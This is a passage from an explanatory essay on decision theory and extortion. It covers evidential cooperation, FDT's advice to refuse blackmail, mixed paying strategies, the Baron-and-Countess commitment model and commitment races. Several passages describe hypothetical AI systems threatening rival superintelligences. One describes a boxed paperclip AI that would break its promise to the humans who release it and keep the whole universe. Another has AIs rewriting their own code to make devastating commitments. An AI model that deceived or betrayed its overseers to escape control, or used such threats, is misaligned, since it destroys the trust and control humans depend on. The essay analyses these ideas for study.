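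Extending ECL to extortion is therefore a further step, because the rule of thumb about hurting others doesn't clearly forbid a successful threat. The rule plainly forbids pressing the button, which destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost to Alice. But a successful threat costs Bob $1,000 and gains Alice $950, which is hardly a "comparatively small gain".

### Sparing someone who cannot retaliate

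Oesterheld argues, in a section headed "No reciprocity needed", that the agents whose choices are correlated with Alice's do not have to be the ones she benefits. Bob has no button, so he can neither reward nor punish her, but sparing him still gives her evidence that Carol will spare her.

One of the paper's examples arranges six players in a circle. Each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2 for herself, so nobody can directly repay the player who benefits her. If they play repeatedly, they could still cooperate for causal reasons, with each player copying what the previous one did. But a player's giving would benefit her only after everyone else had given in turn, and a single player who kept her $2 would break the chain. Superrational cooperation works even if they play only once, and it works as well with six hundred players as with six, because it depends only on how closely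 each player's choice is correlated with that of the player before her.

Alice would most like a rule under which everyone except her refrains from extortion. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who hopes that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to care about his name, but they share his wish to be an exception, so if he acts on it, he should expect them to do the same. Sparing only those who can retaliate would fail in the same way. If Alice has no button that can hurt Carol, then Carol, following the same rule, would extort her.

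Oesterheld allows an agent to refuse to cooperate with anyone who does not cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational agent knows that this rule will never be used against her, so she can adopt it without fear of being excluded. This leaves a large gap in the argument against extortion, because if Bob is a convinced causal decision theorist who would extort anybody he could, Alice can threaten him and still expect Carol to spare her. Oesterheld notes that the rule would also exclude young children, animals and most philosophers, and takes this as a sign that superrationality cannot replace ordinary moral concern. The evidential argument therefore protects weak agents only if they would have shown the same restraint had they been strong.

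### The chain of stronger and weaker agents

For Carol to spare Alice for the same reason that Alice spares Bob, there must be someone above Carol, and someone above that agent too. The argument therefore assumes a chain in which each agent spares those below her in the hope that those above will spare her.

Oesterheld models such a chain as a "donation ladder". Each player on a long list can give the next player $5 or keep $2, and nobody knows her place on the list. A player probably has someone above her who is in the same position. If she gives, she can expect to receive $5, so she should give.

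When the players know their places, cooperation can unravel. The player at the top has nobody above her and keeps the $2. The second player knows this and has no reason to give either. The third can work out what the second will do, and so on down the list. Oesterheld suggests that players far from the top might avoid this outcome by not following the chain of reasoning. If the player in forty-second place reasons only that the player just above her is in nearly the same situation, both may give. The players could also all commit to giving before learning their places, or be updateless from the start.

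A chain is harder to sustain with extortion than with donation. In the donation ladder, an agent stands to gain $5 by giving up $2, so a *D* of 0.4 is enough, whereas Alice needs 0.95 to refrain from extortion. Even if the correlation is perfect, she must be more than 95% sure that there is somebody above her who might extort her.

The argument for restraint is weaker if a strong agent can threaten everyone below her. Suppose twelve agents are ranked by strength and each decides whether to extort all the weaker ones. The agent in eleventh place has ten above her and one below, so she should refrain if *D* is above 0.095. The agent in seventh place has six above and five below, so she needs a *D* of about 0.79. The agent in sixth place has five above and six below and would need 1.14, but *D* cannot be more than 1. The top six will therefore extort even if their choices are perfectly correlated.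 Once the seventh agent sees this, she knows that her own restraint cannot be evidence of theirs, so she has no reason to hold back. The same reasoning then applies to the eighth agent, and so on down to the eleventh.

Not knowing one's rank strengthens the case for refraining, but less than it might seem, because being the stronger party is itself evidence that one has more to gain from extortion than to fear from it. An agent who knows nothing about her rank should expect as many agents above her as below, and so needs a *D* of 0.95 to justify refraining. But an extorter has already met someone weaker. Having met that agent at random in a long chain, she should expect about two thirds of the rest to be below her and one third above. If she would extort everyone below her, she would need a *D* of 1.9. The figure falls to 0.95, which is at least possible, if each payment costs the target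 twice what it brings the extorter.

In the extreme case, an agent is certain that nobody is stronger than she is. Then *N* is zero and the evidential argument gives her no reason for restraint, however closely the others resemble her. Only the updateless argument could still apply to her. The usual reply is that nobody can be certain of being the strongest.

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) makes this reply. A newly built superintelligence works out that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that an older one could easily destroy it. It plans to build weapons and threaten the older machine with them unless it gets some territory. To prepare, it simulates the oldest superintelligence and finds that this machine is also afraid. The oldest machine cannot tell that it is the oldest, because evidence of a rival a thousand light years away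 would take a thousand years to arrive. Each machine is therefore better off if the stronger always spares the weaker, and the two agree on that.

The older machine then adds a clause to the agreement to protect the biological civilization that will one day create it, and vows to destroy any superintelligence that would not have promised this protection. So in the story, even the rule of sparing the weak depends partly on a threat.

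Three comments from readers of the story bear on extortion. One points out that the machines must value additional territory less and less the more they have. A machine without diminishing returns would rather have a 50.001% chance of the whole universe than be certain of half of it. Similarly, if an agent is indifferent to risk, the only thing that counts against extortion is the value that extortion wastes. Another reader suggests that a machine should kill every younger rival it finds, because a machine that is still alive is probably the oldest. A third answers that the machine might still meet an older one whose light has not yet reached it.

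Oesterheld's thought experiment about a powerful civilization has the same structure. A civilization discovers a much more primitive one, and its leader's advisers recommend destroying the primitive one. Most civilizations hide their strength, so none of them knows which is the most powerful. Oesterheld thinks the leader should ignore the advisers if the civilizations' decisions are correlated strongly enough. He adds that hiding may help keep the peace, because if all civilizations boasted of their power, the strongest would discover that it had nothing to fear.

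### Encounters elsewhere in the universe

Few people on Earth can expect to meet ten agents who are stronger than they are, reason as they do and are still undecided about extorting them. According to ECL, encounters elsewhere in a large universe can make up the shortfall. Oesterheld argues that the universe probably extends far beyond what anyone can observe. In a common cosmological model, space is infinite, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply a vast number of parallel worlds. Many agents elsewhere probably face similar decisions.

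These agents will never have any contact with Alice, so they cannot threaten her, and they matter only if she cares about something they can affect. If she only wants money in her own account, distant extortion takes nothing from her and *N* does not increase. But if she wants art to flourish or suffering to be rare everywhere, other agents with the same goal will sometimes be targets, and whatever they lose is a loss by her standards too. This also gives the strongest agent on a planet a reason for restraint, because agents elsewhere who share its goals may be weak.

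With enough agents, even a weak correlation can matter. In one of Oesterheld's illustrations, 99.99% of all agents are not correlated with us, but a billion are, and each of these is 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. We can then expect ten million more agents to cooperate if we cooperate than if we don't.

Agents who share Alice's goals will also be extorters, however, and their gains count in her favor, so it would be a mistake to put a billion in place of *N* in the condition for restraint. Suppose there are *M* such agents, that each has one chance to extort and faces one possible extorter, and that dollars measure progress toward the goal. If Alice's choice is equally good evidence about everyone, her decision to extort should lead her to expect 950*MD* in additional gains and 1,000*MD* in additional losses. The net loss of 50*MD* exceeds the $950 she would get from Bob if *MD* is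 more than 19. With a *D* of 0.01, that requires more than 1,900 agents who share her goals, which is a very small number for a large universe.

So a large universe can make up for a small *D*, but a small difference in correlations can reverse the conclusion. An agent's choice may well be better evidence about agents who share her goals than about those who don't, a possibility Oesterheld raises but doesn't settle. If it is about 5% better, the gains and losses cancel, and if it is any better than that, Alice should extort. When targets lose twice what extorters gain, it would have to be more than twice as good before she should extort. The number of agents therefore matters less than how wasteful extortion is and how evenly the correlations are spread.

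ECL also does not require the strong to treat the weak as equals. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximize one weighted sum of their goals, with weights that give everyone the same expected gain compared with not cooperating. Equal weights would not achieve this. A millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes the same weight as her own would spend half her fortune on them and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld does not consider the case of an extorter who, in measuring her gain, may count the ransoms she could have collected without cooperation and expect the compromise to make up for them.

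### Critch's argument for shared norms

Distant agents who want to cooperate still have to work out what others would want from them. In *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023), the mathematician Andrew Critch argues that they should begin by reasoning about what most civilizations would accept, rather than by looking for individual trading partners. Stories about trade between civilizations that never meet usually have each one simulating the other simulating it, and so on endlessly. Critch thinks his approach takes less computation and is more useful. Civilizations could then converge on shared norms as well as trades, and could support a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade.

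Agreement of this kind may look circular, since each civilization follows a norm only because it expects others to. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm. Suppose we can prove that *x* holds whenever it is provable that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. By the lemma, *x* itself is then provable, and the derivation takes only six lines. Agents who are willing to comply on those terms therefore do so, without simulating each other.

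Critch's main candidate for a norm that would emerge is respect for boundaries, which means crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Skin, fences, firewalls and national borders all count as boundaries. Critch's examples include the norms that one company should not have free access to another's bank accounts and that aliens should ask before visiting Earth. The essay does not apply this to extortion, but it easily could. Alice's button reaches into Bob's account without his consent, and she is using it to obtain consent that he would not otherwise give. A norm of respecting boundaries would require her to leave him alone even if she had never calculated *D*.

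Critch offers the claim about boundaries as plausible and explicitly puts off arguing for it at length. He also says that such norms do not enforce themselves and that people break them constantly. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically.

The main reply comes from a review posted below the essay. The reviewer agrees that distant agents would rely more on abstract reasoning than on simulation, but sees no convincing mathematical model for the claim about boundaries. The reviewer also doubts that proofs like Payor's are practical outside very simple games. It is also unclear whom the norms would protect, since humans might not be advanced enough to count, or other agents might already see them as defectors who may be exploited because of how they treat animals.

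The reviewer's most important objection for extortion is that the usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return, and agents with less to fear from others will find this less compelling. If Alice thinks there is only a 5% chance that she will ever face a stronger agent, then even with perfect correlation she should spare Bob only if being extorted would cost her more than $19,000, and she has only $10,000 to lose.

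## The view that refusing to pay is what stops extortion

Neither argument for restraint gives Alice much reason to spare Bob if she has always known that nobody could extort her. But she might still spare him if she is sure that he won't pay, because her button is then useless to her, whatever she thinks about Carol. Some defenders of FDT therefore treat extortion as mainly a problem for targets to solve. Extorters will usually leave a known refuser alone, even if they don't fear being extorted themselves.

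Refusing looks like a mistake once the threat has arrived, because paying would hurt Bob far less than the button would. Defenders of this view need to explain why a rational target would still refuse.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares offer an explanation using a case called "Mechanical Blackmail". A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She can predict perfectly how the victim would respond, and she starts the program only if she predicts payment. The program then sends the victim a letter.

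The program gives the blackmailer the commitment that Alice lacks, because the blackmailer cannot back down later. It also makes her cautious. She risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she has to be more than 99.9% sure that the victim will pay.

CDT and EDT agents both pay, because the program is already running and they see a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows that they reason this way, and so sends them the letter. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing.

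Fiona, who follows FDT, refuses. The blackmailer decided whether to write to her by working out what her decision procedure does when a letter arrives, and she is now running that procedure. If it pays, the blackmailer foresaw this and sent the letter, and she loses $1,000. If it refuses, the blackmailer foresaw that and left her alone, and she loses nothing. She prefers the second outcome, although she is holding a letter that would not exist in it. She learns from the letter that she is choosing what to do on receiving one, but she doesn't treat its arrival as fixed, because it depended on the choice she is making.

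If the blackmailer is never wrong, Fiona never gets a letter and never has to lose the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. An agent who pays always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. An agent who refuses gets it only when the blackmailer makes a mistake, so her expected loss is 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900. Fiona refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer misjudged her. She then loses $1,000,000 for the sake of a policy that is $100 cheaper on average. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper gives this rate as 0.011%, but that must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

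In general, Fiona refuses if the error rate is below the demand divided by the harm. This threshold is 0.1% in her case but 10% in Bob's, where the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $10,000. Suppose Alice predicts Bob's answer before she threatens him, and mistakes a refuser for a payer 5% of the time. Refusing then costs Bob $500 on average, while paying costs him $1,000. Refusal is Bob's better policy as long as Alice is right about refusers more than 90% of the time, which doesn't require her to be a superhuman predictor.

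Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a stranger case, "XOR Blackmail". A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who knows the truth, and is known to be honest, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that it is sent only if either the rumor is false and she will pay, or the rumor is true and she won't. An EDT agent pays, because once she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, homeowners who would pay lose $900 more on average than those who would refuse.

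This is not extortion, since the predictor doesn't threaten any harm. But the case is awkward for an agent who refrains from extortion on evidential grounds, because the reasoning that leads her to spare Bob also leads her to pay anyone who can arrange for her payment to be good news.

### Is it rational to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to FDT's advice to refuse. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing now won't deter anybody later. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Even if the blackmailer would probably have left you alone had you been the kind of person who refuses, Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

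Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He also questions whether FDT agents really do better. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also includes the letters they never receive. Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should include those letters. Even then, he says, the result depends on the environment, since somebody might punish agents for using FDT.

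*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, replies that someone could just as easily punish agents who use CDT. It also argues that Schwarz's case is irrelevant because FDT agents never end up in it. They never would if the blackmailer were infallible, but Schwarz's blackmailer isn't. In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of the review, some readers called the case logically impossible, while others pointed out that people do stupid things and may well blackmail a known refuser. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that a refuser might get the letter.

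A better reply accepts that the case is possible and looks at how rare it is. *The omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1* compares an almost certain loss of $1 with a one-in-a-googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of losing $1,000,000. At those odds, refusing is clearly the cheaper policy. But the objection then depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. If ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing a $1 demand only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than once in a million times, so an FDT agent pays any ordinary blackmailer the $1. A reader of Schwarz's review pointed out that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He is right, but such a case is very far from any that a human target will face.

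A contributor to the LessWrong discussion offers another defense of refusal. To predict you, the blackmailer has to consider what you would do with the letter, so the "you" reading it may exist only in that prediction. If so, refusing means the real you never gets a letter. Another reader replies that a blackmailer might predict your answer from your body language, without creating a second mind that could wonder whether it is real. And if the prediction did involve such a mind, CDT might also recommend refusing, because the simulated refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone.

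Schwarz proposes another way to get the benefits of refusal. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride, who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* objects that changing what the agent wants only replaces the problem with an easier one. The chess computer Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find the correct decision theory. But pride deters Alice as well as FDT does, because she only needs to believe that Bob will refuse, whatever his reasons.

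*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a way around the argument about rationality. In its example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish something embarrassing unless you pay $100. He loses a little by making the threat, so he wouldn't have made it if he had expected you to refuse. Everyone agrees that you should commit beforehand to refusing if you can. The post therefore recommends a general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, without insisting that each act of keeping it is rational in itself. It treats whether a real person could keep the commitment when her life was at stake as an empirical question.

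Bob may also be tempted to break his commitment not to pay because doing so would save him money. If Alice misjudges him and threatens him, keeping the commitment costs him $9,000 more than breaking it would. He benefits from it only when she judges him correctly. If she suspects that he will give in, it won't protect him.

### Paying some of the time

Bob may not have to refuse every time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, the two sides are settling on a price, and both do worse if they fail to agree. Some defenders of FDT also apply their bargaining strategy to threats.

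The ultimatum game illustrates this view. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who accepts any offer will get very low ones. If she rejects everything below an even split, she gives proposers a reason to be fair, but she gets nothing when someone offers her $4. The proposed strategy is to accept unfair offers at random, just rarely enough that the proposer would do better with an even split. If he offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so his expected share is slightly below the $5 he would get from an even split. If he offers $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. On average she gets about $3.33 from the $4 offer and $0.55 from the $1 offer, instead of nothing.

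With threats, the outcome to encourage is the default, in which Alice leaves Bob alone and gains nothing. She breaks even if he pays about 36.7% of the time, so he can pay slightly less often than that and still make her threat unprofitable. The following figures, like the others about Alice and Bob, are new calculations. They assume that Alice always presses the button if Bob refuses to pay.

| Bob's policy | Alice's average gain from threatening | Bob's average loss if she threatens |
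|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$950 | $1,000 |
| Pay 36% of the time | −$10 | $6,760 |
| Pay 20% of the time | −$250 | $8,200 |
| Never pay | −$550 | $10,000 |

Paying 36% of the time reduces Bob's loss from a mistaken threat by about a third. Always refusing is better than always paying only if Alice threatens him by mistake less than 10% of the time, but paying 36% of the time is better than always paying at any error rate below about 15%.

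Alice can't get around the policy by raising her demand, because Bob then pays less often. If she asks for $5,000, her break-even rate falls to 10%, and he pays slightly less often than that. The policy works best against threats that are expensive to carry out. If pressing the button costs Alice $5,000, Bob can pay 84% of the time, and his average loss from a threat is only $2,440. In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim could pay 99.8% of the time, and a blackmailer who knew this would still lose about $1,000 on average by starting the program.

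The mixed policy, however, leaves little room for error. If Bob pays 36% of the time but Alice thinks he pays 38% of the time, she expects to gain $20 and threatens him. If he never pays, she has to overestimate his chance of paying by much more before she threatens him. So he has to choose between a policy that deters her reliably and one that hurts him less when deterrence fails, and the best balance depends on how accurately she can estimate his chance of paying.

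He also needs to know how much she loses by pressing the button. If he overestimates that loss, he will pay too often and make extortion profitable. The strategy's proponents recommend refusing if he knows nothing about her payoffs. Neither policy deters an extorter who has committed to making and carrying out threats whether or not they are profitable.

### Why a refuser should not threaten her own copy

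The advice to refuse is meant for targets, but it also affects how an agent should behave as an extorter. If Alice and Bob are copies who always refuse but also make threats and carry them out, each averages −$5,275 when a coin toss decides their roles. This is the worst result of the four policies compared earlier. Threatening someone who always refuses can only lose money, and an agent who always refuses should expect her copy to refuse too.

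Alice can reach this conclusion without fearing Carol or anyone else. She knows that she would refuse if somebody threatened her, and she infers that Bob would too. Threatening him would cost her $550, or $50 if she dropped the threat after he refused, while leaving him alone would cost her nothing.

This reason for restraint avoids several weaknesses of the other two. It still applies after the toss, when Alice can see that she has the button. It doesn't depend on her odds of being the extorter, and it applies even if she is the strongest agent. A CDT agent can also accept it, because Alice uses her similarity to Bob to predict how he will answer and then considers only what her threat would cause. She doesn't have to treat her choice as evidence about what Carol will do.

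This view also requires less similarity between agents. If Alice expects to carry out her threat when Bob refuses, she should leave him alone if she thinks he is more than about 63% likely to refuse. The argument based on Carol's choice requires Alice's and Carol's decisions to match 97.5% of the time when only one $1,000 payment is at stake.

Bluffing weakens the argument. If Alice can drop a refused threat and lose only the $50, she profits on average when more than 5% of her targets pay, so she is deterred only if she is at least 95% sure that a target will refuse. Empty threats don't harm Bob if he refuses them, but someone who sends them to many people can profit from the few who pay.

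The main weakness of this argument is that it gives no reason to refrain from extorting people who would pay. Suppose Alice refuses all threats and threatens only people she expects to pay. She gets $0 against a copy of herself, the same as if she never extorted anyone, and $950 against someone who pays. So an agent who refrains only because her target would refuse should prefer this policy to never extorting.

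### Targets who cannot or do not refuse

Defenders of FDT generally accept this consequence, and some warn against assuming that FDT agents are kind, even to each other. These agents cooperate when it gets them more of what they want. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if he expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000, but she takes both boxes if someone filled them without regard to what she would do. Similarly, she cooperates with her twin in the prisoner's dilemma but defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever she does.

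Their main example is an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose that humans have it locked in a box and would release it in exchange for half the universe. To get their half, the humans would have to be able to read the AI's intentions and release it only if it really would pay. But they don't understand it well enough to tell whether it would keep its promise. Perhaps they think there is a 50% chance that it would, and release it because they don't expect better odds from the next AI. They would then release an AI that was going to betray them just as readily as an honest one. An FDT agent would therefore keep the whole universe, since it gets out either way and can make more paperclips by breaking its promise.

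Threatening the AI works no better. The humans might say that if it betrays them and they survive, they will create many copies of it and make those copies miserable. On this view, the AI would ignore the threat, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them. The same decision theory also leads it to take whatever the humans can't make conditional on its behavior.

These examples are about betrayal, not extortion, but someone who always pays is in much the same position as the rock. Bob may never have thought about how to answer threats, or he may be a CDT agent who sees that paying would leave him better off than refusing. He might find it impossible to refuse because the threat is to his child. He might even be determined to refuse, but Alice can't tell him apart from someone who would pay. In all of these cases, his policy gives Alice no reason to leave him alone.

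Whether Alice should exploit him still depends on who else she expects to meet. An FDT agent would cooperate with the rock if, say, 10% of her opponents were rocks and the other 90% cooperated only with agents who cooperate with rocks. Similar incentives could protect people who can't refuse threats. Suppose one in ten of the agents Alice meets is a helpless target, from whom she could gain $950. The other nine would each do her a favor only if she is the kind of agent who spares the helpless. She should then spare them if each favor is worth more than about $106 to her. If nine in ten are helpless instead, each favor has to be worth more than $8,550.

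The number of such agents therefore matters less than how much they have to offer. The defenders of FDT who give these examples doubt that agents who insist on fair treatment for the helpless have enough to offer to change the result. They cannot measure this, especially when the agents include civilizations nobody has observed. But if these defenders are right, an agent who refuses every threat may still do best by extorting people who pay.

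## The view that extortion can be rational

If Alice follows CDT, she has even less reason to spare people who pay. She ignores any evidence her choice gives about Carol's, and threatens Bob if and only if she expects the effects of doing so to be good for her.

Extortion may well have bad effects for the extorter. If Bob is certain to pay but the police have a 10% chance of catching Alice, a fine of more than $9,500 would make the threat unprofitable. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. Baumann also tentatively expects a reputation for making threats to hurt extorters more often than it helps them. So a CDT agent often has good reason not to extort, but she has none if she can act in secret against someone who can't retaliate.

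CDT also makes it harder to extort others, because Alice won't press the button once Bob has refused. Baumann points out that targets might ignore threats from a pure CDT agent, although the same agent would give in to a credible threat from someone else.

### Making a costly threat believable

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways an extorter can make a costly threat plausible. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the extorter's rational choice would be, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler did by actually being irrational.

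A forfeit would solve Alice's problem cheaply. Suppose she gives a lawyer $600, which she loses if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. After a refusal, pressing costs her $500 and backing down costs her $600, so even a CDT agent would press. If Bob pays, she gets the $600 back. Uncertainty might also be enough, since Bob should pay if he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press. (These figures, like the later ones about Alice and Bob, are new calculations.)

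More recently, extorters have been able to bind themselves with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out their terms automatically. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, describe a scheme in which the extorter threatens to reward somebody else. Suppose Bob makes $5,000 from a supplier who would drop him for $300. Alice could commit to paying the supplier $400 to leave unless Bob gives her $1,000. If Bob refuses, she has no reason to pay the supplier, so the scheme works only if her commitment is binding.

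Thomas Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), is mostly about deterring attacks, but extortion raises the same problem. Schelling observes that it may not matter how much carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it, provided that others believe the threat. For example, pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them. In a novel by Joseph Conrad, the London police leave a bomb-maker alone because they believe he would blow up himself and anyone who tried to arrest him. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the person who carries it out. Baumann's third ratio, which compares these two harms, is therefore a rule of thumb rather than a requirement.

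Schelling often recommends giving up one's own options. An army that has burned the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy must decide whether there will be a fight. When two parties are heading for a collision neither wants, the advantage often goes to the one who leaves the other the last clear chance to avoid it. The program in Mechanical Blackmail works this way. But Schelling also notes that a threat can't work on someone who is unable to hear or understand it.

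### The Baron and the Countess

Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* shows how commitment can win the game for an extorter. Yudkowsky presented the model at a workshop, and Armstrong wrote up his own understanding of it. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and wants money to keep quiet. If he reveals the affair, each of them loses 100. If she pays, 10 passes from her to him. The Baron's payoff comes first in each pair:

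| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| Baron keeps quiet | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

The Countess can only pay or not pay. The Baron chooses a tactic, which specifies what he will do in either case. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea back to a 1956 paper in which Schelling wrote that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice". The Baron has four tactics, and he evaluates each one by supposing that the Countess knows he has adopted it:

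| Baron's tactic | Countess's best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | (0, 0) |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | (−100, −100) |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Don't pay | (0, 0) |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | (10, −10) |

Only the last tactic, blackmail, earns the Baron anything, so he adopts it and the Countess pays. He never has to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter how badly revealing it would hurt him. Armstrong jokes that he could also vow to burn down his palace and sell his children into slavery. But the harm to him is irrelevant only if the Countess is certain to pay. Otherwise, he needs her to pay more than 100/110 of the time, or about 91%, compared with 37% for Alice.

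According to Armstrong, the Baron has to act after the Countess, so that he can react to her choice but she can't react to his. He must also be able to commit to a tactic beforehand, and she must find the commitment plausible. For two AI systems that can read each other's source code, these become conditions on how they reason. The Countess must treat the Baron's tactic as a fixed fact she can't influence, and he must know that she does. Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", which the predictor in Newcomb's problem also has. The Baron and the Countess can't both have it, because each would have to be right that the other takes his or her decision as given.

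Readers of the post asked why the Countess couldn't have committed herself never to pay. One answered that whoever commits first wins, so a vow from the Countess comes too late once the Baron has committed himself. If he does threaten her, she evidently hadn't made one. Another denied that either side commits first, because an agent's source code already settles what it will do, and the agent can only tell others what that is. Another suggestion was that being first means getting the other side to learn of your commitment before they have made their own. One reader foresaw an arms race in which the Countess vows to publish the affair herself if the Baron blackmails her and the Baron vows to blackmail her regardless, continuing until one of them gives way or both are miserable.

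Yudkowsky also replied to correct the post, pointing out that the model shows only that a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. She could instead decide not to pay, whatever the Baron does. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats", but another comment pointed out that nobody yet had a decision algorithm that did this reliably.

### Is a vow to refuse also a threat?

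Even if the Countess can vow to refuse, it isn't obvious that her vow should take precedence over the Baron's. A vow to refuse all threats whatever the cost looks rather like a threat itself. Bob is in effect telling Alice to leave him alone or she will lose $550 and he will lose $10,000. If Bob ought to keep to this policy even when it ruins him, then perhaps Alice ought to keep to a policy of threatening everyone and punishing every refusal, even when it costs her $550.

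Unlike Alice, Bob asks only for the default. Alice can avoid any loss by doing nothing, whereas Bob loses money whether he pays or refuses. This may well be a good moral reason to side with him. But FDT compares policies by their payoffs and has no rule that gives the default a special status, so this difference doesn't determine which of them should back down.

The following table gives Alice's gain or loss first and then Bob's:

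| | Bob never pays | Bob always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens everyone and punishes refusals | −$550, −$10,000 | +$950, −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens only people who will pay | $0, $0 | +$950, −$1,000 |

Two combinations are stable, meaning that neither player could do better by changing policy alone. In one, Alice threatens everyone and Bob pays. In the other, Bob never pays and Alice leaves him alone. Her second policy never does worse than her first in this table, which is some reason to expect her, rather than Bob, to give way. However, that comparison takes Bob's policy as given, and she commits herself in order to change it.

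Letting the players read each other's source code doesn't remove the problem. Baumann thinks the extorter might verifiably commit to the threat and the target might pay, but finds it just as plausible that the target refuses and the extorter gives up. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites a theorem by Moshe Tennenholtz about games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Any feasible outcome can be stable in such a game if it leaves each player better off than the worst the other could force on them. Suppose Alice successfully extorts Bob half the time. She gains $475 on average, while she could guarantee herself only $0. He loses $500 on average, while she could force him to lose $1,000. This outcome can therefore be stable, as can one in which she extorts him 1% or 99% of the time.

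Baumann also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If an AI system can predict a human perfectly but the human can't predict the AI, the human can make commitments that the AI will see, but can't see the AI's commitments. On this view, an extorter who can predict her target may foresee that he has already decided to refuse.

Outsiders who try to deter extortion face the same problem of timing. Armstrong gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who vows to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) analyzes such a "threat to the threat" in a three-player game. The threat works if the protector commits first but fails if the protector commits last, because by then carrying it out would leave the protector worse off, and everyone knows this.

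### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences, and don't care how their options arose, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone they think might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would damage their reputations too much. The first to commit can therefore control much of what the others do, so every agent has a reason to commit quickly.

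As in the argument about the Countess, "first" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others and makes its own commitments, not to clock time. An agent submits to whatever commitments it has learned about so far, so one that keeps thinking before it commits may discover that others have already committed, and it will then do as they want. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each has an incentive to commit early, when it knows less.

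Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each decide, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments require them to fight an all-out war. Updatelessness doesn't prevent this, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and agents have an incentive to do it as soon as possible. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem, but expects AI systems to find it easier than people do to make credible and devastating commitments, since an AI system could alter its own code.

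*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

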